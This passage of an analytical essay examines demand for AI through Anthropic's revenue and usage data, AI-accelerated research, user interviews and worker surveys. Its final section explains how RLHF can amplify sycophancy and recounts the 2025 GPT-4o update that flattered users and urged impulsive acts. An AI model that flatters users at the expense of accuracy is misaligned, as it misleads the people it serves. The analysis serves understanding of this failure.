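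AI use is less evenly spread when measured by computing power than by number of questions. Anthropic matched each work conversation to the occupation that usually does the task. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those for the worst-paid third. The pattern is loose, though. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. The overall pattern may simply reflect longer tasks in well-paid work. But customers mostly pay Anthropic for the amount of computing they use, so recipe requests contribute much less to its revenue than their number would suggest.

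### Requests that nobody makes

Usage records measure demand for existing products among people who already use them. ChatGPT had reached about 10 percent of the world's adults by mid-2025, so the study has no data on the rest. Even users ask mainly for what they think a chatbot can do. A man who needs someone to lift his mother out of the bath will not ask ChatGPT to do it, so the care that Lawrence's British participants wanted hardly appears in the records. The teachers in Deming's example may use ChatGPT for paperwork because paperwork is their greatest burden, or because it is the part of their job that a chatbot handles best.

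The design of a product also changes what people ask of it. In the June index, the median chat that produced a blog post took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt, although the requests were similar. Anthropic estimates that two-thirds of the extra freedom people give Claude Code comes from delegating more of the work on the same tasks. If Anthropic moved customers from chat to Claude Code, its records would show growing demand for agents even if the customers' wants hadn't changed.

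A request can also succeed without meeting the need behind it. The 5 a.m. records do not show whether the person got back to sleep. Anthropic tried to learn more by linking use to survey responses from about 9,700 people. Of these, 86 percent said AI made their work faster and 69 percent said it made their work better. The sample is far from typical, since only 12 percent were women and about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US employees. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, which would remove most people who had tried Claude and given up. Sixty-eight percent of respondents said they learned more with AI, but Anthropic notes that people's skills can erode even while they report learning.

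### Is investment running ahead of use?

Spending is another way to compare demand-pull with technology-push. If customer demand is driving development, developers should run short of computing power, and their revenue should exceed their plans. If developers and investors are driving it, investment should grow faster than use, and some of the new capacity will sit unused until customers need it.

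Anthropic looked like a clear case of pull in early 2026. According to the French technology site Clubic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that revenue and use had grown in the first quarter at a rate of about 80-fold a year. The company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth. At those rates, use would roughly triple in a quarter while capacity grew by a factor of about 1.8, so a company that started the quarter with just enough capacity would have ended it with about 40 percent less than it needed.

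The best revenue figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) summarises it, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) adds a third-quarter figure from media reports. Most other published figures are unaudited run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year. The run rates for Anthropic come from Fortune (2026), Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, and those for OpenAI come from Axios.

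| | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | Half-year accounts, which US rules do not require auditors to check |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | Media reports |
| Anthropic's run rate, May 2026 | $47 billion | Fortune, unaudited |
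| Anthropic's run rate, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source, unaudited |
| Anthropic's run rate, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | Company disclosure, unaudited |
| OpenAI's run rate, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources, unaudited |

The OpenAI figure is the least certain. The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion in August, and a jump that large in about six weeks suggests the two figures may not measure the same thing.

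Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Its revenue grew about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second, but only 1.45-fold from the second to the third. Four quarters at the slower rate would multiply revenue by 4.4, well short of the tenfold growth the company had planned for. Still, if fourth-quarter revenue equals the third quarter's, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion, nearly 11 times that of 2025.

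Customers also now pay much of the cost that investors used to cover. Anthropic spent about two dollars on computing for every dollar it earned in the first half of 2025, and 55 cents a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion. It had therefore spent about $9.4 billion of investors' money, while customers had paid it about $21.3 billion since the start of 2023. On this rough measure, customers have paid for more than two-thirds of Anthropic's spending, nearly all of it since the beginning of 2025. Investors paid for the early models and customers for the later ones, which fits the order Walsh found in the chemical industry.

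Spending across the industry looks more like technology push. Tom's Hardware reported that, after first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from the year before, with much of it going to data centres. Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July that Amazon and Alphabet had raised their plans further. These companies earn most of their money from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, so they can build for years before AI customers cover the cost.

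The number of firms using AI has grown far more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of US firms using it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of firms reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent, although the share of large firms using agents widely rose from 27 to 40 percent.

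The Census figure is weaker evidence of push than it seems, because it counts the firms that use AI, not how much they buy. A bank that replaces fifty chatbot subscriptions with thousands of coding agents counts as one user before and after. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that this kind of growth is common, since the company's customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who left. McKinsey's figure is harder to dismiss. Firms may be passing their savings on to customers, or the profits may come later, but the figure is also what one would expect if many firms were buying AI because their rivals had.

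Long construction times make the comparison harder too. Anthropic has to book much of its computing power years before it knows how much its customers will use, so even a company that invested only to meet demand would have to spend before the demand arrived. The $725 billion could therefore be a response to demand that the four companies expect, and only later use will show whether they expected too much.

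Once a company has signed the contracts, however, its incentives change. NDTV Profit puts Anthropic's spending commitments at $900.9 billion, about half due by the end of 2030. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay "regardless of actual usage", including $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. If demand is lower than Anthropic expected, it will have a strong reason to find new uses for the computing power it has already promised to pay for. This would be an example of what Winner called reverse adaptation.

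The revenue Anthropic appears to need depends on whether its commitments are treated as capital or as running costs. Mint's *Anthropic's $1 trillion AI bet* describes a Financial Times calculation that treats them as $1 trillion of capital. A 20 percent return on that would be $200 billion a year after tax, or about $241 billion before tax at a 17 percent rate. With an operating margin of 40 percent, Anthropic would need revenue of about $602 billion, more than Alphabet, Apple, Meta or Microsoft takes in today. But most of the commitments are for computing that Anthropic will rent, and the 40 percent margin already subtracts rent as a running cost. Anthropic needs to earn enough to pay that rent each year, not a 20 percent return on the total. By that simpler test, its position is tight but not absurd, since about $70.7 billion falls due in the year from September 2026, compared with an annual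 revenue run rate of $81 billion. Anthropic would still have to pay its staff and other costs, and its payments will rise in later years.

Some of the money invested in AI also returns to the investors as sales. Google, AMD and Broadcom sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, and they are among the companies that plan to invest a combined $26 billion in it. When a supplier helps finance its customer, the supplier's sales are poor evidence of demand from anyone else.

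Paying customers are few compared with the people who use chatbots. Five of them provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and about 250 each brought in at least $10 million over the past year. If effective demand shapes Claude's development, these companies have most of the influence. Another 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, or around $2 billion, came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), a reprint from Barron's, says these customers probably included other AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers.

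### Developers as their own customers

AI companies also use their own models to build the next ones. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude wrote about 80 percent of Anthropic's production code by June 2026. According to the prospectus, Claude wrote 90 percent of contributions in September.

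Output per engineer has risen just as steeply, by the company's own count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The prospectus says that in the third quarter they contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures measure the volume of code, so they would double if a model wrote twice as many lines to do the same job.

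Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of the work while people supervise. In a September post, it put the share at under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to produce these estimates, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has checked some of this by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarises the findings. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still direct the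 research, and much of the gain comes from their use of models as assistants.

Staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the rate of progress rose to only 1.9 times what it had been. These figures could both be right if much of the research has not become faster. If half the work went 12 times as fast and the other half did not change, the whole would go only about 1.85 times as fast. The 1.9 figure is also an average over a year, most of which came before that model existed. Or the staff may have overestimated their productivity, since METR relied on interviews and informal polls for their answers.

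Outsiders can't easily judge which explanation is right. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publishing the evidence would give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement of data that Anthropic supplied.

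Anthropic's employees are already struggling to follow what their AI agents do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they build tools to monitor the agents instead. An employee still makes the first request but may never see much of the work that follows.

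Both companies expect to go further. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress". Anthropic describes a future in which Claude continuously improves later versions of itself, but says this is not inevitable. In Thezvi's reading, the prospectus makes this self-improvement the core of the business plan and includes a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

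One can see all this as ordinary demand. Engineers, like other people, have tedious work to do, and makers of machine tools have always used machine tools. Anthropic's customers also pay for help with coding, so a model that helps Anthropic's engineers will probably help them too. If faster research leads to better products, the public may benefit without having asked for it.

The comparison with machine tools fails when a developer builds a model for its own research, because the same company requests the model, pays for it and judges the result. A factory that buys a lathe can send it back, and the maker then learns that something was wrong. METR found that unreleased models, which no customer could buy, accounted for much of the acceleration. Customers can still influence this work by refusing to buy the resulting products, but that feedback comes late and gives developers little detail.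 In the terms used earlier, the demand claim is true here only because the developer's own wish to build better AI counts as demand.

While METR was carrying out its assessment, Anthropic's head, Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless its rivals do. Its models were meanwhile improving about twice as fast as a year before. Competition explains this pace better than human need does, because Amodei would prefer to go slower if everyone else agreed to.

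## What people say they want, and whether developers are building it

Records of chatbot use leave out anything people want but wouldn't think to ask a chatbot for. Interviews can reveal some of these wishes, because people can describe things they want that no product yet provides. The largest such effort so far is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026.

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. In total, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, speaking 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone the same main questions, plus follow-up questions based on their answers. Claude then sorted the transcripts by each person's main wish and all the worries they raised.

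### Nine wishes

The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude sorted the answers into nine groups, and about 1 percent of people expressed no wish.

| Main wish | Share | What people hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing over routine work to concentrate on harder problems |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Growth, better health or emotional support |
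| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules, chores and remembering things |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, hobbies and rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income or security |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress against disease, poverty or climate change |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting or expanding a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | A personal teacher |
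| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making games, films, music or books |

About a third of Claude's users wanted more room in their lives, whether time, money or attention. Just over a quarter wanted to do better work or build a business. DeepMind's founders hoped that AI would help with the world's hardest problems, but fewer than one in ten users put that first. Each person was counted in only one category, so others may have shared the hope. Many who put it first had a personal reason. A Polish software engineer, for example, wanted a cure for a daughter's neural disorder.

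What people wanted also varied with what they lacked. People in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia more often wanted to start a business, and they saw AI as a way to do it without investors or staff. North Americans more often wanted help managing busy lives. In East Asia, 15 percent wanted financial independence, the highest share of any region, and many connected it with supporting their parents.

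### What the time was for

Many people first asked for productivity. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, people who had wanted their emails automated said they wanted more time with their families. An office worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. For an American health worker who receives 100 to 150 messages a day from doctors and nurses, the benefit came at work, where less paperwork left them with more patience for the nurses and more time to explain things to patients' families.

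The follow-up question probably caused some of this change. Few people would say "more work" when asked what they hope efficiency will bring them, so the split between "professional excellence" and "time freedom" depends partly on how long the interviewer kept asking. The second answer is still valuable because it gives the purpose behind the request. A developer who sees only a request to draft an email cannot tell whether the user wants to get more work done or go home earlier.

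AI can't guarantee that people will have more free time. Half the people interviewed mentioned saving time as a benefit, and 37 percent had experienced it. But 17 percent had experienced what Anthropic calls illusory productivity, in which checking the AI's work uses up the time it saved, or other people start to expect more. A freelance programmer in France said that the balance between work and rest hadn't changed, and that you just had to run "faster and faster" to stay in place. Similarly, the scheduling assistant did what the staff asked, but new meetings took up the time it saved.

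When the interviewer asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards their wish, 81 percent said yes. The most common kind of help was faster work, at 32 percent, followed by a partner for thinking through problems, at 17 percent, and learning, at 10 percent. A single small step at any time was enough for a yes, so someone who once left work early thanks to AI counts the same as a Ukrainian who cannot speak and built a program with Claude that reads their messages aloud to friends. Among the 19 percent whom AI had not helped was a German who wanted it to clean the windows and empty the dishwasher so they could paint and write poetry, but who said that so far it was the other way around.

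People's most common worry was unreliability, which 27 percent mentioned. Jobs and the economy came next, tied with the loss of human control over decisions at 22 percent each. Sixteen percent feared that people would lose the ability to think for themselves. About 7 percent mentioned that AI might escape control or cause human extinction, and 11 percent had no worries. Almost 12 percent thought AI was too restricted, while 11 percent thought it was too permissive or too quick to agree with its users.

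The same people often had both hopes and fears. Those who valued emotional support from AI were about three times as likely as usual to fear depending on it. Some were also worried by getting what they had asked for. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a later analysis of these interviews, found that people whose work AI had sped up the most were more worried about losing their jobs.

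### Who answered, and who was asking

Everyone in the study already used Claude, so it mostly missed people who had tried it and given up or had never wanted it. Their views probably differ. In a separate survey, Anthropic found that 54 percent of people who use AI every day at work worry about job loss, compared with 70 percent of those who don't use it at all.

The sample also leans towards rich countries. North America and Western Europe supplied nearly half the interviews, while Sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15 percent of the world's people, supplied about 2.5 percent. Wishes differ between regions, so the nine shares would change if Anthropic weighted them by population. The shares describe Claude's users, a narrower group than the "people" in the title.

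The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* points out that the interviewer asked for positive visions first and was a product of the company running the study. Some people treated it as the product they were discussing. A South Korean who had lost a friend after confiding in Claude instead told the interviewer, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." Others may have been too polite to criticize Claude while talking to it.

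These problems mostly make AI look better than it is, so the 81 percent figure deserves more suspicion than the finding that 17 percent had lost the time they saved, which Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate. The interviews are most useful for showing what kinds of things people want and how often a wish for software is really a wish for something else. They are much weaker evidence of how common each wish is.

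### Which tasks workers would hand over

Developers can't tell from a wish for more time with family which tasks to automate. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) at Stanford asked workers about specific tasks. They started from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation and kept the tasks that people do on a computer at least monthly. Between January and May 2025, they collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 workers in 104 occupations. They called the resulting database WORKBank.

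Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves. For each task, they first considered how much they enjoyed it and how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do it. They then rated how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do all of it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Shao and colleagues call this rating "automation desire."

Workers' average rating was above 3 for 46.1 percent of tasks. Strong feelings were less common, with 7 percent averaging 4 or more and 6 percent averaging 2 or less. Tax preparers rated scheduling appointments with clients 5, the maximum, while editors rated writing articles and stories 1.6. In the arts, design and media, only 17 percent of tasks averaged above 3. One worker in that group wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation."

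When workers rated a task 3 or higher, their most common reason, given in 69 percent of cases, was that automation would free up time for more valuable work. This reason assumes that they would keep their jobs and choose how to spend the time. An employer might instead give them twice as many clients or hire fewer people, and the ratings do not measure whether workers would still want the automation in that case.

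Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but AI may be well suited to some of them. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used patents to identify tasks that current or near-future AI could plausibly do or speed up. Workers associated these tasks more with creativity, happiness and the freedom to decide how to work. They associated tasks less exposed to AI with relationships and meeting people in person. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that the main danger is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment.

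That conclusion goes beyond their evidence. They surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, imitate workers' answers for 10,131 tasks. When they used only the human ratings, the results for happiness and freedom held up, but the result for creativity did not. They also counted differences as small as 0.1 on a five-point scale. AI may be slightly better suited to the pleasant parts of computer work, but that doesn't establish that AI is taking those parts away from workers. An illustrator who uses AI to resize drawings, for example, may enjoy the job more.

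WORKBank also has a five-level scale of human involvement, from an AI that works entirely alone to one that cannot work without continuous human help. For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers chose a higher level of involvement than AI experts did. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the workers' most common choice was an equal partnership. Shao and colleagues treat these answers as what workers desire, but the workers were rating how much collaboration each task would need. A worker who expects AI to make mistakes would choose a high level even if she wanted to hand over the task completely.

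### Are start-ups ignoring workers?

To compare what workers want with what AI could do, Shao and colleagues had 52 AI researchers and engineers rate how well the AI of early 2025 could automate each task. At least two experts rated each task. Shao and colleagues then used the experts' and workers' ratings to sort the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Workers' desire | AI's ability in early 2025 | Share of tasks |
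|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light | High | High | 43.1% |
| Red Light | Low | High | 31.6% |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

The zones use a fairly low cutoff for high desire. Nearly 56 percent of tasks count as high-desire, but only 46.1 percent averaged above 3, so the high-desire group must include some tasks that workers felt neutral or lukewarm about.

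AI's ability to do a task was only weakly related to how much workers wanted to hand it over. The correlation was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It should have been higher if developers had been working on what workers wanted. Shao and colleagues also matched the tasks to companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor in young start-ups, and found that 41.0 percent of the matches were in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, where workers had little desire for automation. The researchers call this one of several "critical mismatches" between what workers want and what developers are building.

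The two low-desire zones contain 44.2 percent of all the tasks, so if start-ups had chosen tasks at random, about the same share of matches would have fallen there. The actual share was 41.0 percent, so start-ups avoided unwanted tasks very slightly, if at all. Shao and colleagues found no significant difference between the zones in the average number of start-ups per task. Start-ups therefore appear indifferent to workers' wishes. If they had set out to automate the tasks workers wanted to keep, the share would have been well above 44 percent.

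Even the indifference may be partly an illusion, because workers in the same occupation disagreed so much. Shao and colleagues used a statistical model to account for differences such as age, income and attitudes to AI. The variation that remained had two parts, 0.066 from differences between tasks and 1.254 from everything else. The tasks' share was therefore

0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.05

or 5 percent. Who was answering mattered far more than which task they were rating.

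Averaging several ratings removes some of this noise. The team collected 7,016 ratings, which works out at no more than about eight per task. With eight ratings, the share of the variation in the averages that reflects the tasks themselves is roughly

(8 × 0.05) / (1 + 7 × 0.05) = 0.30

Noise on this scale makes any correlation look weaker than it is. A standard correction divides 0.17 by the square root of 0.30, giving about 0.31, which is still modest but nearly twice the published figure. Noise could also hide a real tendency for start-ups to favour the tasks workers want automated. Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis on 238 tasks with more agreement among workers and found similar shares in each zone, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the rating of any one task.

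A language model matched companies to tasks by reading each company's description and deciding whether the people who do a task were among the company's main intended users. So a start-up that sells editors a fact-checker could match the task of writing articles, even though its product doesn't write them. The count of matches also doesn't account for money, and it leaves out the largest AI developers.

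The clearest imbalance is between occupations. The start-ups concentrated on software and business analysis, and often targeted the work of computer programmers and their managers. Research papers on AI agents were more concentrated in the R&D Opportunity zone, where workers wanted help that AI could not yet give, but most of them also concerned computer science. Neither pattern is surprising, since developers know their own work best and programmers buy a lot of software.

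Shao and colleagues also compared workers' wishes with use of Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations with the highest average desire accounted for 1.26 percent of that use, compared with nearly 10 percent if all 104 occupations had used Claude equally. But occupations differ greatly in size, and a chatbot couldn't do many of the tasks on workers' lists. Payroll clerks, for example, badly wanted AI to issue and record corrections to people's pay, which would require access to the payroll system. Their absence from the usage records may mean that nobody had built the product, or that employers had not allowed it.

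The experts' ratings are more than a year old, and companies have since sold far more capable agents. As AI improves, tasks move out of the two low-ability zones. If AI could do everything on the list and workers' wishes stayed the same, the Green Light zone would grow from 43 to 56 percent of tasks and the Red Light zone from 32 to 44 percent. Better AI would therefore be able to do more of the tasks workers want to hand over, but also more of those they want to keep. Their wishes may also change, since many who wanted to keep a task in early 2025 did not trust AI to do it properly.

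### Straight answers and other kinds of machine

People also care about how AI behaves while it helps them. Ranjit and colleagues asked workers what traits an AI helping with their tasks should have, then asked 197 developers what traits they would give it. Both groups rated twelve pairs of traits on five-point scales.

The widest gap was between workers' preference for a straightforward system and developers' leaning towards a polite one. It averaged 1.6 points in the 16 economic sectors where it was significant, and was especially large in production, engineering and science. An engineer with a faulty machine, for example, wants to know what to check next, and courtesies delay the answer. The human ratings alone gave nearly the same result, so it does not depend on the ratings GPT-4o generated to imitate people's.

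Some of the other gaps are weaker. The paper reports that workers want practical AI while developers prefer imaginative AI, but that difference was significant in only two of 19 sectors. The averages also leave out every sector without a significant gap, so they overstate the disagreement across the whole economy. Workers and developers agreed that AI should be personalised and give thorough answers.

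The developers came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys, and most had ordinary jobs in software, data or IT. Few of them are likely to decide how ChatGPT or Claude behaves. Their preference for politeness suggests that developers' tastes may influence a model's manner, but companies also choose that manner by testing what users like. Workers may say they want blunt answers and still give higher ratings to friendly ones.

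In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) make the more radical complaint that developers have chosen the wrong kind of product, putting too much effort into general-purpose chatbots at the expense of specialised tools. A search engine returns a list of sources for people to compare, while a chatbot usually gives one confident answer and does little to invite disagreement. They think people who rely on chatbots gradually lose the skill and motivation to work things out for themselves. Employers require staff to use chatbots, and investors build data centres to run them, which leaves less money and talent for anything else.

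Ghosh and colleagues also argue that chatbots automate the wrong activities. They cite the writer Joanna Maciejewska, who wanted AI to do her laundry and dishes so that she could do art and writing, and complained that it was doing the art and writing instead. The German with the dishwasher had the same complaint. Ghosh and colleagues think that choosing to automate creative work instead of housework reflects disdain for domestic labour.

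Developers' priorities explain only part of this, because emptying a dishwasher and providing the social care that Lawrence's participants wanted are both harder to automate than making pictures.

In interviews, Claude's users also spoke more favourably of chatbots than Ghosh and colleagues do, praising AI for being patient, always available and free of judgement. A student in India whose professor teaches 60 people and takes few questions could ask Claude any questions at 2 a.m., "including the dumb ones". Sliders and menus, which Ghosh and colleagues suggest as alternatives, would probably not have served that student as well. They acknowledge that conversation helps some people, such as language learners and people with certain disabilities, and say they object to its dominance. The interviewees had kept using a chatbot, however, so they were likely to approve of chatbots.

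The paper by Ghosh and colleagues offers no new data, and neither the interviews nor WORKBank compared a chatbot with a different kind of product. Researchers could give two groups the same model, one through a chat window and the other through a tool designed for a particular job. They could then compare how well each group did the job and how much each could do without help a month later. If the specialised tool did better on both counts and people still bought the chatbot, Ghosh and colleagues would have a strong case that buyers were choosing badly.

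Krier also expected many specialised products, but thought customer demand and the cost of running large models would produce them. Ghosh and colleagues want governments to help by buying specialised systems for schools and hospitals and funding open models that communities can adapt. Both could be partly right, because businesses that pay for a lot of computing have good reason to want a smaller, specialised tool, while a person with a free chatbot account has little influence over what developers build next.

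### When buyers and workers want different things

Knowing exactly what workers want would not settle what developers should build, because the people those workers serve may want something different. In WORKBank, ticket agents rated their desire to automate tracing lost baggage at 1.5, one of the lowest scores in the database, but a passenger would be glad of any machine that found the suitcase sooner. Court clerks gave 4.33 to automating the task of telling people when to appear in court, but someone facing a frightening hearing might prefer to hear that from a person who can answer questions.

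Workers, customers and employers can reasonably want different things. Work exists partly for the people it serves, and if workers could veto any automation they disliked, customers would often face higher prices or longer waits. London taxi drivers, for example, would probably have vetoed navigation software. A start-up that automates a Red Light task may be serving a real need, and WORKBank's data can't rule that out because they don't include the views of customers or employers.

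This is a good answer to anyone who treats the workers' ratings as a verdict on AI, but it works only if the people who buy AI have good reason to consider everyone else. An airline might buy a baggage system that finds suitcases faster, or one that finds them no faster but needs fewer agents. Only the first would help passengers, and either could hurt the agents. If the airline chooses the second because it is cheaper, the purchase still counts as demand for AI, even though neither the passengers nor the agents wanted it.

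The survey also leaves out future workers. Many of the tasks people most wanted to hand over involve keeping records and filing documents, and junior staff often learn a job by doing this work. Ghosh and colleagues argue that chatbots are removing the simple work through which beginners become experts. An experienced accountant may be glad to hand over routine entries, but a graduate who would have learned from them may not be hired, and so would be missing from a survey of accountants.

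Workers usually have little say in which tasks are automated. Ranjit and colleagues note that managers, vendors and technical teams decide, often under pressure to cut costs. They suggest that employers consult workers first, negotiate with unions over AI, and let staff representatives see how the systems assign and evaluate work. Employers would then learn which tasks workers want to keep, though workers would still not have the final decision. The airline's agents, for example, might say that they would happily give up typing bag descriptions into a database as long as they could still phone the passenger themselves.

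## Systems trained to please or to succeed that did something else

AI developers constantly ask people which of two answers they prefer and train their models on the results. They also train models to succeed at tasks that a computer can check. In 2025 and 2026, models trained by these methods did things that users had not asked for and that developers then tried to stop, even though approval and success both seem like good stand-ins for what users need.

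### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an assistant to score well with a reward model, which has learned to predict people's choices. Suppose raters compare a flattering answer with a candid one and pick the flattering one 60 percent of the time. To reproduce those choices, the reward model has to score the flattering answer higher by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

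Developers don't train for the highest score alone, because the assistant might drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, so training maximises

average score − *w* × distance from the original model

Here *w* is the penalty weight, and the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the assistant's answers have moved. The best solution multiplies the original odds of the flattering answer by e^(gap/*w*). If the original model gave each answer half the time and *w* is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the assistant flatters 98 percent of the time. Moving from 50 to 98 percent raises the average score by about 0.20 and adds a penalty of only 0.06.

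The table shows how often the trained assistant flatters users, starting from an even split.

| Raters who prefer flattery | *w* = 1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 12% | 2% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the assistant reproduces the raters' split exactly, but with a weight of 0.1 it almost always follows the majority. Although 40 percent of raters wanted candour, almost nobody gets it. If 60 percent had preferred candour, the same process would have nearly eliminated flattery.

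Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved general versions of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Mild training increases agreement with users' mistakes if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. The outcome also depends on how often the original model gave the flattering answer. If it did so 0.01 percent of the time, the training in the example would raise that to only 0.6 percent.

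Training can make an assistant more candid even when most raters prefer flattery. Suppose there are ten possible corrections, and a flattering answer beats each of nine 60 percent of the time but loses to the tenth, which is unusually clear and kind, 99 percent of the time. The flattering answer's average advantage in log-odds is then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09. Mild training therefore makes the assistant more candid, because the strong preference for the one very good correction outweighs the weak preference against the other nine.

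Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models, which are trained on human feedback to score answers, favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken hint from the user. For each question they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When they had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, it agreed with users more often on those questions and less often on the others.

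The mathematics assumes unlimited data and perfect training, which no developer has. It also suggests that developers could correct the problem by subtracting points when a system agrees with a false claim. In the example, subtracting 0.41 would restore the even split. But developers would need software that reliably detects such agreement, which is hard to build because people often imply a belief without stating it.

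Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

### Four days in April

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

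OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

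Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval. It sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

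Users' reactions probably helped cause the problem, and they also helped OpenAI find it within a weekend. Users give a thumbs-up to a single answer, and a single compliment is pleasant, but someone who uses the model for two days may notice that it praises everything.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block future launches when testers had good reason for concern, even if trial users liked the product. This may well be the right way to serve users, but it means that the company's judgement of what people need, as well as user demand, determines how the model behaves.

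### Do people prefer answers that mislead them?

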